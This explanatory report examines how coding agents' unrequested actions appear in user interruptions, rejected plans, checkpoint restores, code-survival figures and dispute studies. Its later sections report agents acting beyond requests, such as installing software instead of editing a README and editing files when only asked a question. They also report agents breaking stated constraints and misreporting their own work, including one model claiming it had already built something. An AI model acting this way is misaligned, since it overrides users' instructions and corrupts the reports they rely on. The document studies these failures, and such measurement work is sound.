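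An agent that asks before acting gives its user a chance to refuse an unrequested action. Anthropic compared the agent's questions with users' interruptions in 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster, more than doubling in frequency from the simplest tasks to the most complex. Anthropic cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

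Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-chat: users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask for clarification. They limited this part of their analysis to Claude Code so that they could compare their results with Anthropic's, and grouped the sessions by how much of the committed code the agent had written. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns overall, and between 3.5% and 5.2% depending on the group. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only 3.0% to 3.2%. Users pushed back after a finished turn about ten times as often as they interrupted.

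| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Sessions | Interactive Claude Code use in general | Public projects whose developers agreed to publish their logs |
| Turns interrupted | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2% |
| More frequent event | Questions from the agent | Interruptions by the user |

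The populations differ considerably. SWE-chat covers 589 users, and about 16% of its sessions come from the logging tool Entire's own project. Developers working on a company's private code might write vaguer requests or face more restrictions, either of which would give the agent more reasons to ask. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because logs reach the dataset only with a commit. Those sessions probably contain more interruptions than average. When Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, interruptions that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful were among the most common failures. Including the missing sessions would probably raise the interruption rate and widen the disagreement with Anthropic.

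How often the agent asks questions also depends on the kind of work. In SWE-chat, it stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested, so a sample with a larger share of code writing would contain more questions. The 6.8% is higher than the interruption rate for any of the three groups of sessions, but users also interrupted more during code writing, so questions may not have outnumbered interruptions there.

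Changes to Claude Code are a limited explanation for the low rate of clarifying questions in 2026. Anthropic states that auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask, which should reduce the number of questions. But the rate was already low before auto mode became the usual default in August, and Baumann and colleagues found that the rates of questions and interruptions had stayed fairly stable since January. Models released between the two studies may also ask less, but neither study isolates that effect.

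The most likely explanation is a difference in what counts as a question. As an example of the agent asking for clarification, Baumann and colleagues give `AskUserQuestion`, a tool that presents the user with structured options. The agent called it 8,601 times across the 229,000 prompts in the dataset, or about four times per hundred prompts. That is close to the clarification rate they report, which suggests that they counted calls to this tool. Such a count would miss questions that the agent asks in ordinary text at the end of its turn, such as "Should I update the tests as well?"

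Anthropic seems to have counted more broadly. It had Claude analyze 500,000 completed turns to see why the agent stopped, and the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). The agent also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), request credentials or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). An agent can easily do any of these in plain text. For example, a request to run a test and paste in the output doesn't fit well in a menu of options.

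The SWE-chat transcripts are public, so researchers could count the plain-text questions and see whether the order reverses. Without that count, the two studies don't show that Claude Code became less willing to ask. They agree more closely on how often users interrupt, with estimates ranging from one turn in 30 to one in 11.

### Interruptions at the end of planning

Interruptions come disproportionately often when the agent finishes planning. Baumann and colleagues found that `ExitPlanMode`, the call that ends planning, was the last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions, although it accounts for just 0.1% of all calls in the dataset. File-related shell commands preceded about as many interruptions, but they make up 12.3% of all calls, so that is about what chance would predict.

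When a plan is ready, the harness shows it to the user. According to Anthropic, the user can approve it and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or choose "No, keep planning" and say what to change. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent at this point, before it changes any code.

Some of these cases may really be rejections, because the harness has already stopped to ask a question and a user who presses Escape is dismissing a prompt rather than halting work in progress. If Claude Code accounts for the same share of prompts as of sessions, about 69%, then an interruption rate of 4.5% implies roughly 7,000 interruptions, and 14.7% of those is a little over 1,000. The dataset contains only 2,966 `ExitPlanMode` calls, so users would have stopped the agent at about a third of them, or somewhat fewer if many interrupted turns contained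 no tool calls. Such a high share is easier to explain if many users were rejecting the plan they had just read. Researchers could check this by looking at the decision recorded after each call.

Users also have more time to object to a plan than to almost anything else the agent does. A file command may finish in a fraction of a second, while a plan stays on the screen until the user responds. The concentration of interruptions at plans therefore doesn't mean that plans are a hundred times as objectionable as other steps.

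Rejected plans could still help analysts find unrequested work, because the transcript contains both the user's request and the agent's description of what it intended to do. If a user asks for a faster login page and the plan includes replacing the database, an analyst can spot the extra item without inferring the agent's intentions from its edits. The user might have rejected the plan for another reason, such as a poor choice of method, and their next message will often make the reason clear. Either way, the agent had only proposed the extra work, and the user may have prevented it by rejecting the plan.

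### A README edit that began with installation commands

In one example from Baumann and colleagues, a user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. The agent began running shell commands to install software instead of editing the file. The user interrupted it and resent the original request word for word.

A user who had left something out would normally add it when repeating the request, and one who had changed their mind would ask for something else. This user evidently thought the first request was clear and wanted the agent to do what it said. Together with the commands themselves, the repetition is good evidence that the agent did something the user hadn't requested.

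A more charitable reading is that the agent ran the commands to test installation instructions, which READMEs often contain, before changing the text. If the edit depended on that test, the commands were arguably needed for the task, even though the user didn't want them. To settle this, an analyst would have to check what the update was supposed to say.

Only the transcript makes it possible to ask that question. The telemetry would record any installation command that ran as an accepted tool call, whether the user or a rule had allowed it. The interruption might fall under corrections in Anthropic's table of reasons, along with cases where the user supplied a forgotten technical detail. Baumann and colleagues chose the case as an example, so it doesn't show how often interruptions have this cause.

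The interruption also came after the agent had started running commands, and stopping an agent doesn't remove software it has already installed.

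## Undoing changes and restoring checkpoints

In the example session, restoring a checkpoint undid the agent's changes to two test files, but the testing library the agent had installed stayed on the machine. Restoring a checkpoint can undo far more than rejecting an edit can, but it usually covers only files and the conversation.

### Four ways back

A user can reverse an agent's work by undoing a hunk, restoring a checkpoint, asking the agent to revert its changes, or using Git.

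| Way back | What it discards | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a hunk | One block of changed lines | In VS Code, a rejection event for that hunk |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Later file changes, later conversation, or both | Varies by tool, and some list no event for it |
| Asking the agent to revert | Whatever the agent changes back | A user message and new tool calls |
| Using Git | Uncommitted changes in the files the user picks, or the changes in one commit | Nothing in the agent's logs if the user runs the command; a new commit if the user reverses an old one with `git revert` |

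Undoing a hunk is the most precise of these because it leaves the rest of the turn in place. The opposite action, Keep, isn't always a deliberate choice. Microsoft notes that when a user stages a change (marks it for the next commit), VS Code automatically keeps the matching pending edit.

Asking the agent to revert its changes is the most flexible method, since the agent can also uninstall a package or delete a branch it created. But the agent may revert them badly or undo too much. For example, if it reverses one edit by running a Git command that discards every uncommitted change in the file, it also erases the user's own edits.

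The user's message is often better evidence than any button press. Someone who types "take out the time limit change, I didn't ask for that" identifies the action and gives the reason. Without the text, the log shows only another prompt and more edits. Suppose a Claude Code user in Manual mode has accepted eight edits and rejected two, an acceptance rate of 80%. The user then asks the agent to reverse two of the eight and approves both reversals. The reversals count as accepted edits, so the rate rises to 10 out of 12, or 83%, even though the user has kept only six of the original ten edits.

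### How checkpoints work

In Claude Code, Anthropic describes the process as follows.

1. The user sends a prompt, and Claude Code creates a checkpoint before the agent starts work.
2. Claude Code tracks the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools.
3. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, or presses Escape twice while the input box is empty. A menu lists the prompts from the session.
4. The user picks a prompt and restores the code, the conversation or both.
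5. If the user restores the conversation, the chosen prompt reappears in the input box, ready to edit or resend.

Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes the snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Other agents save at different moments and offer different choices.

| Feature | When it saves a state | What the user can restore |
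|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, `/rewind` | Before each prompt | Files, conversation or both |
| VS Code, Restore Checkpoint | Before each request | Files and conversation together |
| Cursor, Restore Checkpoint | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Files |
| Gemini CLI, `/rewind` | Before each prompt | Files, conversation or both |
| Gemini CLI, `/restore` | Before each file change the user approves | Files and conversation together |
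| Cline, Restore | After each tool call | Files, conversation or both |

In VS Code, the user points at an earlier request, selects Restore Checkpoint and confirms. This returns the files to their earlier state and removes the later requests from the conversation. In sessions that support editing an earlier request, doing so also makes VS Code revert the file changes from that request and all later ones, then send the new wording to the model.

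Cursor is a code editor built around AI. According to the company, its checkpoints are stored on the user's machine, separate from Git, and track only the agent's changes. Restoring one rolls back all file changes to the time of the chosen prompt, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Cursor 3*.

Gemini CLI has two separate features for undoing changes. One, the `/rewind` command described in Google's *Rewind*, works much like Claude Code's. If the user removes part of the conversation, that part is no longer in the model's context. If the user reverts only the code, the context still includes the edits, and the user may have to tell the model that the files have changed.

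The other command, `/restore`, depends on a feature that is off by default. Google's *Checkpointing* explains that when the user approves a file change, Gemini CLI first saves the whole project in a shadow repository, a hidden Git history separate from the project's own. It also saves the conversation and the tool call it was about to run. Restoring brings all of this back and proposes the call again, so the user can run it, modify it or ignore it. The log could then contain two decisions about the same proposal.

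Cline, an open-source agent, also uses a shadow repository. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, it saves a snapshot after every tool call, including shell commands. Cline recommends using these snapshots with auto-approval, so that users can let the agent work quickly, review the result and restore an earlier state if something is wrong. When users follow that advice, objections that would have appeared as rejections appear as restores instead.

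### What a restore leaves behind

Some checkpoints track the agent's edits, while others copy the whole project. Each approach has a cost.

In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, `/rewind` tracks edits made through the agent's editing tools. It normally leaves the user's own edits in place, along with most files changed by shell commands. In Claude Code, however, if the agent has also edited the same file with an editing tool, a restore can undo the shell command's changes to that file, and possibly the user's edits too. Claude Code also skips certain linked files and usually doesn't undo edits by subagents.

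Copying the whole project covers changes made by shell commands, but a restore can then discard the user's work. GitHub warns in a guide to Copilot CLI that a rewind reverts everything in the workspace since the snapshot, including manual edits, deletes any new files, and can't be undone. In what appears to be a newer version, GitHub describes a rewind that restores only the files Copilot changed and leaves the user's later edits in place.

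The whole-workspace design also has size limits. Copilot CLI skips files over 10 MB and, according to GitHub, saves no snapshot for a step in which more than 500 files changed. If a user asks for one fix and the agent reformats an entire large project, the user may be unable to rewind that step.

These methods undo little beyond changes to the project's files. Microsoft warns that restoring a checkpoint in VS Code doesn't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. It advises users to use Git and the affected service's recovery controls. Cline's snapshots contain project files, so they can't restore rows the agent deleted from a remote database either.

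Replit, a hosted service for building and running applications, is a partial exception. Users can choose to include the application's database in a rollback, and they can also roll forward again.

Restoring a checkpoint can undo only part of a package installation. Suppose an agent adds a library to the project's dependency list with an editing tool and then installs it with a shell command. A Claude Code restore removes the line from the list but leaves the library on the machine. The program may keep working on that machine but fail on a colleague's.

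These gaps also mean that a count of file restores covers unwanted edits better than unwanted installations, deletions or deployments. If Claude Code captured no file edits after the selected prompt, its menu doesn't offer to restore the code. A user who objects to an agent's shell commands may therefore have nothing to restore, and the count won't include the objection.

### Whether the logs show a restore

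Anthropic lists no telemetry event for a rewind in Claude Code. The event for a user's prompt has a `command_name` field, which records built-in commands such as `compact`. A typed `/rewind` might appear there, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

Even if it does, counting uses of the command would be a poor way to count restores. It would miss restores made by pressing Escape twice, which opens the same menu. It would also include times when people opened the menu and left, or used it to summarize the conversation without changing any files.

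Transcript entries record which earlier entry they follow, so restoring a conversation might show up as two turns branching from the same point. This is an inference from the fields Anthropic describes. Restoring only the files wouldn't create such a branch.

The original decisions to accept or reject edits remain in the employer's telemetry after a user restores a checkpoint. If a Claude Code user accepts 20 edits and then restores the files to their state before the first one, the acceptance rate is still 100%.

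Similarly, Microsoft lists no VS Code event for restoring a checkpoint and doesn't explain whether a restore also marks the pending edits as rejected. VS Code's no-revert score might fall after a restore, but the score alone wouldn't show whether the user had restored a checkpoint or removed the code some other way.

Gemini CLI logs a `gemini_cli.rewind` event when a user rewinds the conversation. Google doesn't list the possible values of the event's `outcome` field, and it's unclear whether reverting only the code triggers the event. A separate event records slash commands, which should include `/restore`. Telemetry is off by default, but if a company turns it on, it includes the text of prompts unless someone disables prompt logging. An analyst could then read what the user asked for before and after a rewind.

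Cline has the most explicit record of checkpoint use. Its *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* lists a `task.checkpoint_used` event with a task identifier and an action of `create`, `restore` or `compare`. The listed attributes don't show which checkpoint the user chose, whether the restore brought back files or conversation, or how many lines it discarded.

Some restores also remove evidence. When a Copilot CLI user rewinds, the tool deletes the later messages and tool calls from the session. VS Code also removes the later requests from the conversation history. A researcher who receives the session afterward may see no trace of what the agent did wrong. Sessions that users cared enough to roll back could then look better than sessions in which they left a mistake alone.

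The documentation for these tools gives no restore rate. Companies that export telemetry from Gemini CLI or Cline could calculate one for their own developers. Cline might be able to calculate one across its users, because it collects usage telemetry by default, but its description of that telemetry mentions features used, not checkpoints specifically.

Anyone who publishes a restore rate has to say what they divided by. Suppose a Cline user gives the agent one task, the agent makes 40 tool calls, each creating a checkpoint, and the user then returns to the beginning. The restore rate is 2.5% per checkpoint but 100% per task. Claude Code would create one checkpoint for the same prompt, so dividing restores by checkpoints would make its users look 40 times as likely to go back as Cline's.

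A restore may involve no human judgment. Developers using Anthropic's Agent SDK can write programs that rewind files automatically, for example after an error or a failed validation. Software faults can also make changes disappear. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a Cursor user reported losing all uncommitted changes during an active session. According to the reply, the cause was probably a bug, and checkpoints don't use those Git commands.

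### What a restore can mean

Vendors recommend restoring checkpoints for different reasons, only some of which involve a complaint about the agent. Anthropic's examples include recovering from mistakes and trying several approaches without losing the starting point. Cline suggests it when the agent has broken something or misunderstood the user, or when the user wants to try another prompt.

What a user restores helps show why they did it. Someone who rewinds only the conversation keeps the agent's edits, so they probably don't object to those edits. Google's *Manage sessions and history* recommends this option when the code is good but the conversation isn't. Restoring only the files suggests that the user disliked the code but still found the conversation useful. Restoring both is harder to interpret, because a user might do it to start over for any reason.

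The next prompt is usually the best clue to why a user restored a checkpoint. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a login page load faster. The agent compresses the images and also replaces the library that handles passwords. The user restores both the files and the conversation, then sends another prompt.

| The user's next message | Likely reason for the restore |
|---|---|
| "Leave the images alone and speed up the database queries" | The user rejected the agent's approach |
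| "Now try a different image format so I can compare" | The user was running an experiment |
| "Make the login page load faster on phones" | The user wanted to reword the request |
| "Make the login page load faster, but only change the images" | The user was clearing away an unrequested edit |

The last message is good evidence because in it the user forbids something the agent has just done. It isn't conclusive, since the user may have been happy to have the library replaced until the change broke the login. In the original request, the user also hadn't ruled out replacing the library.

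If the user resends the original prompt unchanged, the reason for the rollback is harder to determine. The user may think the agent ignored a clear request, or may hope for a better result because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

When a user restores a checkpoint, Claude Code puts the old prompt back in the input box for editing, which makes it natural to compare the old prompt with the edited one. But by default, an employer's telemetry records only the length of each prompt, so the employer can't tell from it whether the user added a restriction or a detail.

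Even when an unrequested edit clearly prompted the restore, the restore event doesn't show which edit it was. In the login example, the user lost the compressed images along with the new password library. A count of discarded changes would include both, even though the user had asked for one of them.

More frequent checkpoints reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose a Cline agent makes five edits, and only the third is unrequested. The user can return to the state after the second edit, but this also discards the fourth and fifth. With one checkpoint per prompt, as in Claude Code, restoring the files discards all five.

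Restoring a checkpoint discards wanted edits along with unwanted ones, so a restore is probably a better sign that a whole turn went wrong than that the agent added something small and unrequested. A user who likes 19 of an agent's 20 edits can more easily delete the unwanted lines by hand before committing, which creates neither a restore nor a rejection.

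## How much accepted code survives to the commit

Users can still change or delete code after accepting it. A developer might press Keep on a 40-line function, run the program, notice that 15 of the lines do nothing useful, and delete them. The log still contains one acceptance. The agent isn't notified of the deletion and can detect it only by rereading the file.

Code survival is the share of agent-written code still present at a later point, such as a few minutes after acceptance or at the commit. It can therefore capture these silent changes.

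### VS Code's survival scores

VS Code can export two survival scores for Copilot's edits, each between 0 and 1. Microsoft calls them a four-gram text similarity score and a no-revert score, and says it measures both periodically after the user accepts the code. Its guide doesn't include a formula or schedule for either, so the following example assumes the terms have their usual meaning.

A four-gram is a run of four consecutive items, such as characters. The line `timeout = 30` has 12 characters, so it has nine overlapping four-grams, from `time` to `= 30`. Suppose an agent changes `timeout = 10` to `timeout = 30`, and the user accepts the edit but later changes the number to 60. Seven of the nine four-grams remain, for a score of 0.78. Comparing whole lines would give a score of 0, because the user changed the only line the agent wrote.

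If the user changes the number back to 10 instead, the four-gram score is again 0.78, even though the user has completely undone the edit. The no-revert score is presumably meant to separate these cases, and should stay high when the user picks 60 and fall when the user goes back to 10. It is therefore more useful for studying unrequested actions, since someone who never wanted the setting touched will probably restore the old value. But users also revert changes they asked for, for example when the new value breaks something.

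VS Code has a related measure for inline completions, though not for agents' edits. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to VS Code's public source code, counts "accepted and retained characters", meaning the characters of an accepted completion that nobody has modified since. VS Code reports the count after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes. It also records whether the developer has switched to another Git branch in the meantime, which can replace the text of a whole file. If the scores for agents follow a similar schedule, they miss changes that a developer makes to an accepted edit after the last measurement but before the commit.

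The same change includes a tracker that can run until the next commit. It labels the new characters in a file by origin, such as a completion, a chat edit or the user's typing, and reports the totals when the developer commits or switches branches, or after ten hours. The totals give the AI's share of the new text but not the survival rate, because they leave out AI-written characters that someone has already deleted. VS Code labels changes it reloads from disk as "external", and these probably include edits an agent makes through shell commands.

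### Tracing each line to the commit

Measuring survival to the commit requires both the agent's edits and the version the developer committed. SWE-chat has both because Entire links each transcript to a commit. Baumann and colleagues use software that searches GitHub for public repositories with Entire's records and downloads them. By September 2026, it had collected sessions from 707 repositories. Most sessions without Claude Code used one of seven other agents, including Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

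Entire records who wrote each committed line, but it leaves out lines that the agent wrote and later replaced, so this record alone isn't enough to measure how much of the agent's code survives. The researchers therefore reconstruct the agent's work from the transcript.

1. They start with each file as it stood in the previous commit and tag every line as "base".
2. They replay the agent's file-modifying tool calls, such as writes and edits, in their original order.
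3. After each call, they compare the file's old and new text line by line, and tag the lines the agent introduced as "agent".
4. They compare the result with the committed file and count the agent's lines that are still there.

The replay can go wrong if the user and the agent edit the same file at the same time, because the transcript may then not match the real file. The method also counts an agent's line as not surviving if the user changes even one character of it.

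Baumann and colleagues calculate two percentages from these counts:

- **Coding efficiency** = agent-written lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote, including those it later replaced.
- **Code survival rate** = agent-written lines in the commit ÷ agent-written lines left in the files after the agent's last edit.

Suppose an agent writes 90 lines and then, after the user complains, replaces 10 of them with 10 new ones. It has now written 100 lines, and 90 are still in the files. The user deletes 25 of those, rewrites 5 by hand and commits the other 60 unchanged. The coding efficiency is 60 out of the 100 lines written, or 60%, and the survival rate is 60 out of the 90 lines left in the files, or 67%.

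Both differ from the agent's share of the commit. In this example, the agent wrote 60 of the commit's 65 new lines, or 92%. A commit can be almost entirely agent-written even after the user has discarded much of the agent's work.

### What happened to the agents' code

In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached the commit, and the survival rate was 65.4%. Users deleted 29.8% of the lines or left them out of the commit. Agents replaced 8.1%, typically after the user had objected and told them to redo something. Users rewrote the remaining 2.7% or so by hand, so they dropped roughly eleven times as many lines as they rewrote.

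The study also compares collaborative sessions, where the user and the agent both contribute to the committed code, with "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes at least 99% of it.

| | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding efficiency | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Code survival rate | 65.4% | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| Replaced by the agent | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Rewritten by the user (remainder) | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
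| Deleted by the user | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

These figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions whose lines could be matched unambiguously to commits. A match can be ambiguous because one session can contribute to several commits and several sessions can contribute to one.

The figures also exclude sessions in which users wrote all the committed code themselves, which make up 25% of SWE-chat. Many of those users probably wanted only an explanation or help with Git. But this group also includes sessions in which the user discarded all the agent's code and committed their own version, so their survival rates of zero don't enter the average. Sessions that never led to a commit are missing too. The true share of agent-written code that reaches a commit is therefore probably below 59.4%.

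An error in the other direction is also possible. Agents often write temporary files, such as a script to reproduce a bug, and then delete them with a shell command. If the replay tracks only the agent's editing tools, it will count those lines as deleted by the user, who may never have seen them. Some of the 29.8% could therefore be the agent's own deletions.

### Why more code survives in vibe coding

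Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher efficiency of vibe coding. The agent's code may have suited the user better, or the user may have checked it less carefully.

About one percentage point of the nine-point gap follows from the definition of vibe coding. A user who rewrites many of the agent's lines by hand adds human-written code to the commit, so the session no longer counts as vibe coding. Five points come from users deleting less, and the other three from agents replacing less of their own code.

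The security results make it more plausible that users checked vibe-coded changes less carefully. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on the project before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits, in which users kept the most agent code, introduced 0.47 flagged weaknesses per 1,000 added lines, about three times the 0.15 for collaborative commits. Commits with only human-written code introduced 0.12.

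This evidence isn't conclusive, because a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts produced a third of all the findings, and vibe coders may build different kinds of software. Still, a high survival rate is weak evidence that anyone read the code closely. An agent's unrequested additions would also be more likely to survive in sessions where the user reads less.

### From 44.3% to 59.4% in five months

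In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, coding efficiency was only 44.3%. The sample has changed a great deal since then, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that agents became much better at writing code people wanted to keep.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Tool calls per prompt | 5.6 | 8.7 |
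| Sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Vibe coding sessions | 41% | 41% |
| Turns with pushback or an interruption | 44% | 50% |
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |

If the September release includes the April sessions and every session counts equally, the 12,000 or so new sessions would have to average about 67% efficiency to produce the new figure. An increase from 44% to 67% within a few months would be remarkable for the same people doing the same work. Many of the new sessions come from projects that weren't in the first release, and a larger share of them used agents other than Claude Code. The new users may have given their agents easier tasks or reviewed the results less strictly.

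A shift towards vibe coding can't explain the fifteen-point increase. Vibe coding made up 41% of sessions in both releases, and even a change from entirely collaborative to entirely vibe-coded sessions would add only nine points at September's rates.

The pushback figures are also hard to explain by agents simply getting better at producing what users wanted, because users objected in a larger share of turns in the second release than Baumann and colleagues had reported in the first. Within the September data, that share stayed fairly stable from month to month. The difference between the releases may therefore come more from who joined the sample, or how the researchers labelled the messages, than from any change in the agents.

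Better models may well have contributed to the rise in survival. To estimate how much, researchers could follow the same developers using the same agent on the same projects from month to month. They would still have to account for developers coming to trust the agent more, which would also raise survival.

### Whether deleted code came back

Comparing code line by line can overstate how much of it users discard. If a user moves an agent's function to another file and renames its variables, the code is still useful, but the replay counts the original lines as deleted.

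Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand to see how often the deleted code reappeared in the commit. In 92, it did not reappear in any form. In four, it came back with few changes, and in the other four, the committed code somewhat resembled the agent's draft.

Disguised survival is therefore a fairly small problem. If the 100 cases are typical and all eight partial matches count as survivals, about 2.4 percentage points of the 29.8% move from deleted to surviving, which raises coding efficiency to about 62%. Because the sample has only 100 cases, the true share of disguised survivals could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would still add only four or five points to coding efficiency.

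The audit supports the claim that most of the code counted as deleted was really gone. It doesn't show why that code was removed or whether the user had asked for the code to be written.

### What deletion reveals about scope

Suppose a user asks for a function that exports a shop's orders to a spreadsheet. The agent writes 60 lines for the export and another 40 to retry failed network requests. The user didn't ask for the retries, and the export doesn't need them.

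| What the user does before committing | Survival rate | Unrequested lines in the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100% | 40 |
| Deletes the retry code | 60% | 0 |
| Deletes the export code because it is slow, and writes a new version | 40% | 40 |
| Deletes everything | 0% | 0 |

The agent went equally far beyond the request in all four cases, but the survival rate ranges from 0% to 100%. In the third case, the user removed exactly the code they had asked for, so every agent-written line that survived was unrequested. The user may have kept the retry code because it was useful, or may never have noticed it.

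The survival of accepted code to the commit measures how useful the code was more directly than it measures whether the agent followed instructions. It is an imperfect measure of usefulness too, because people also commit code they haven't read.

Counting lines also gives large additions more weight than serious ones. If an agent writes 200 lines of requested code and changes one line to turn off a password check, and the user deletes only that line, the survival rate is still 99.5%. Deleting an unrequested 300-line help page would lower the rate far more, though the page would do little harm if it stayed.

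Both formulas count only lines the agent wrote, so they miss code it removed. If an agent deletes 50 lines of the user's tests without being asked, and the user restores them before committing, neither percentage changes, even though the user rejected the deletion. The formulas don't cover installed packages or deleted branches either.

Coding efficiency falls whether a user deletes the retry code by hand or tells the agent to remove it. The survival rate falls only in the first case, because in the second the lines are gone before the agent finishes. A study that relied on the survival rate alone to find objections would therefore miss many of the cases in which the user explained what was wrong.

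SWE-chat's transcripts allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare a sample of deleted blocks with the user's instructions to estimate how many contained unrequested code. They would need to do the same for blocks that survived, because unrequested code may be just as common in those.

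## Which user objections concern unrequested actions

Rejections, interruptions and deleted lines rarely come with a reason, so researchers read the surrounding conversation to find out what prompted the objection. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,574 sessions. About a tenth of the disputes they found were about something the agent did beyond the developer's request.

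### How the study found disputes

Developers saved 14,789 of the sessions as text files with a tool called SpecStory and stored them in public GitHub repositories. These sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 come from the early months of SWE-chat. About 12,200 sessions took place in editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 in terminals, mostly with Claude Code.

The researchers used OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 for most of the analysis.

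1. The researchers shortened long agent turns but kept every user message in full.
2. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote a record of each dispute, with quotations. It needed the whole session because a complaint in turn 8 may only make sense next to an instruction in turn 3.
3. GPT-5.4 checked each record against its quotations. This second pass kept 16,118 of 29,896 records, or 54%.
4. GPT-5.4 labelled each remaining record, or episode, with a symptom (what the agent did), a cause, an outcome and a resolution.

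The researchers added the checking step after reading 100 early records by hand. In some, the model had flagged agent behavior that the developer never objected to. In others, it had marked work as skipped when the work might only have been missing from the log.

Two people then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine disputes. To test the labels, two researchers labelled 100 episodes and settled their disagreements. GPT-5.4's labels exactly matched theirs for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes, with an average of 82% across all six kinds of label. The researchers also found causes hard to label, initially agreeing on only 65% of them.

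A random sample of 100 episodes would contain only about ten cases of an agent exceeding its request, so the accuracy of that label is uncertain. As a partial check, Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the same steps on 500 sessions and found a similar number of disputes (362 against 340) with a similar mix of symptoms.

### What developers objected to

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editors | Terminals |
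|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Acted beyond the request ("self-initiated overreach") | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
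| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have more than one symptom.

These percentages are shares of visible disputes, so they don't measure how often agents overreach. Actions nobody complained about aren't in the data. The 10.20% is about 1,640 episodes, or eight for every 100 sessions.

Editor sessions had 13.2 disputes per 100 user turns, and terminal sessions had 5.1. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives about 1.5 overreach disputes per 100 user turns in editors and 0.4 in terminals. Constraint violations make up a much larger share of disputes in terminals than in editors, but by the same calculation they are less frequent in terminals, at about 2.5 per 100 user turns compared with 4.3. The agents and tasks also differed between the two settings, so the interface may not be the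 reason for these differences.

### Questions taken as requests, and small tasks made large

Tang and colleagues describe two recurring forms of overreach. In one, the developer asks a question or wants to discuss something, and the agent takes this as permission to edit. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent assumed this was a mistake and changed the slides' proportions. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in 16:9 landscape, so someone had to reverse the change.

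In one of Lim and Neo's test scenarios, the simulated user asks only "how" and "why" questions, for up to three exchanges, and never requests a change. Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 of 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one simulated user asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied that this was fully feasible and that the model had already built it.

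Some of these edits were minor. A human reviewer checked ten of the cases and disagreed with the automated judge on three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents. The judge's rules counted any file edit. Excluding such edits would leave about 55% of the flagged cases, or roughly 29 of the 52, although ten reviews are too few for a precise estimate.

Agents have many opportunities to make this mistake. In SWE-chat, the most common specific kind of request is to explain existing code or behavior, which accounts for 18% of prompts.

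In the other form, the developer gives the agent a narrow task and the agent expands it, for instance by adding infrastructure or changing the program's architecture. The extra work can be competent and even useful, but the developer has more code to read and may have to remove some of it.

### Why the agents did it

The researchers also labelled the cause of each dispute, and could choose at most two causes per episode.

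| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction, for no more specific reason | 36.49% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 26.85% |
| The request was unclear or incomplete | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| The agent chose to do more than the developer requested | 9.47% |
| The agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation | 4.30% |
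| The agent's usual habits overrode a stated preference | 2.44% |

The top two rows of the table cover 63% of episodes, but their labels don't identify a mechanism. For overreach, the most common cause, at 67%, is that the agent knew what the developer had requested and chose to do more. If that label is right, the agent didn't misunderstand the request, but the label largely repeats the symptom and doesn't explain why the agent chose to do more.

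When a transcript includes the agent's reasoning, it can help show whether an objection concerns an unrequested action. In one of Lim and Neo's cases, Kimi K3 noted that the user had asked a question and considered that the question might be inviting a solution. It eventually edited the file, although it had recognized the ambiguity and could have asked the user what they wanted.

### The boundary with misread requests and broken constraints

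Of the overreach episodes, 39.29% are also labeled as misreading the developer's intent. In the slide case, for example, the agent made a change nobody had asked for and misjudged what the developer wanted. The two symptoms also occur in the same session 1.39 times as often as chance would predict, the strongest such link in the study.

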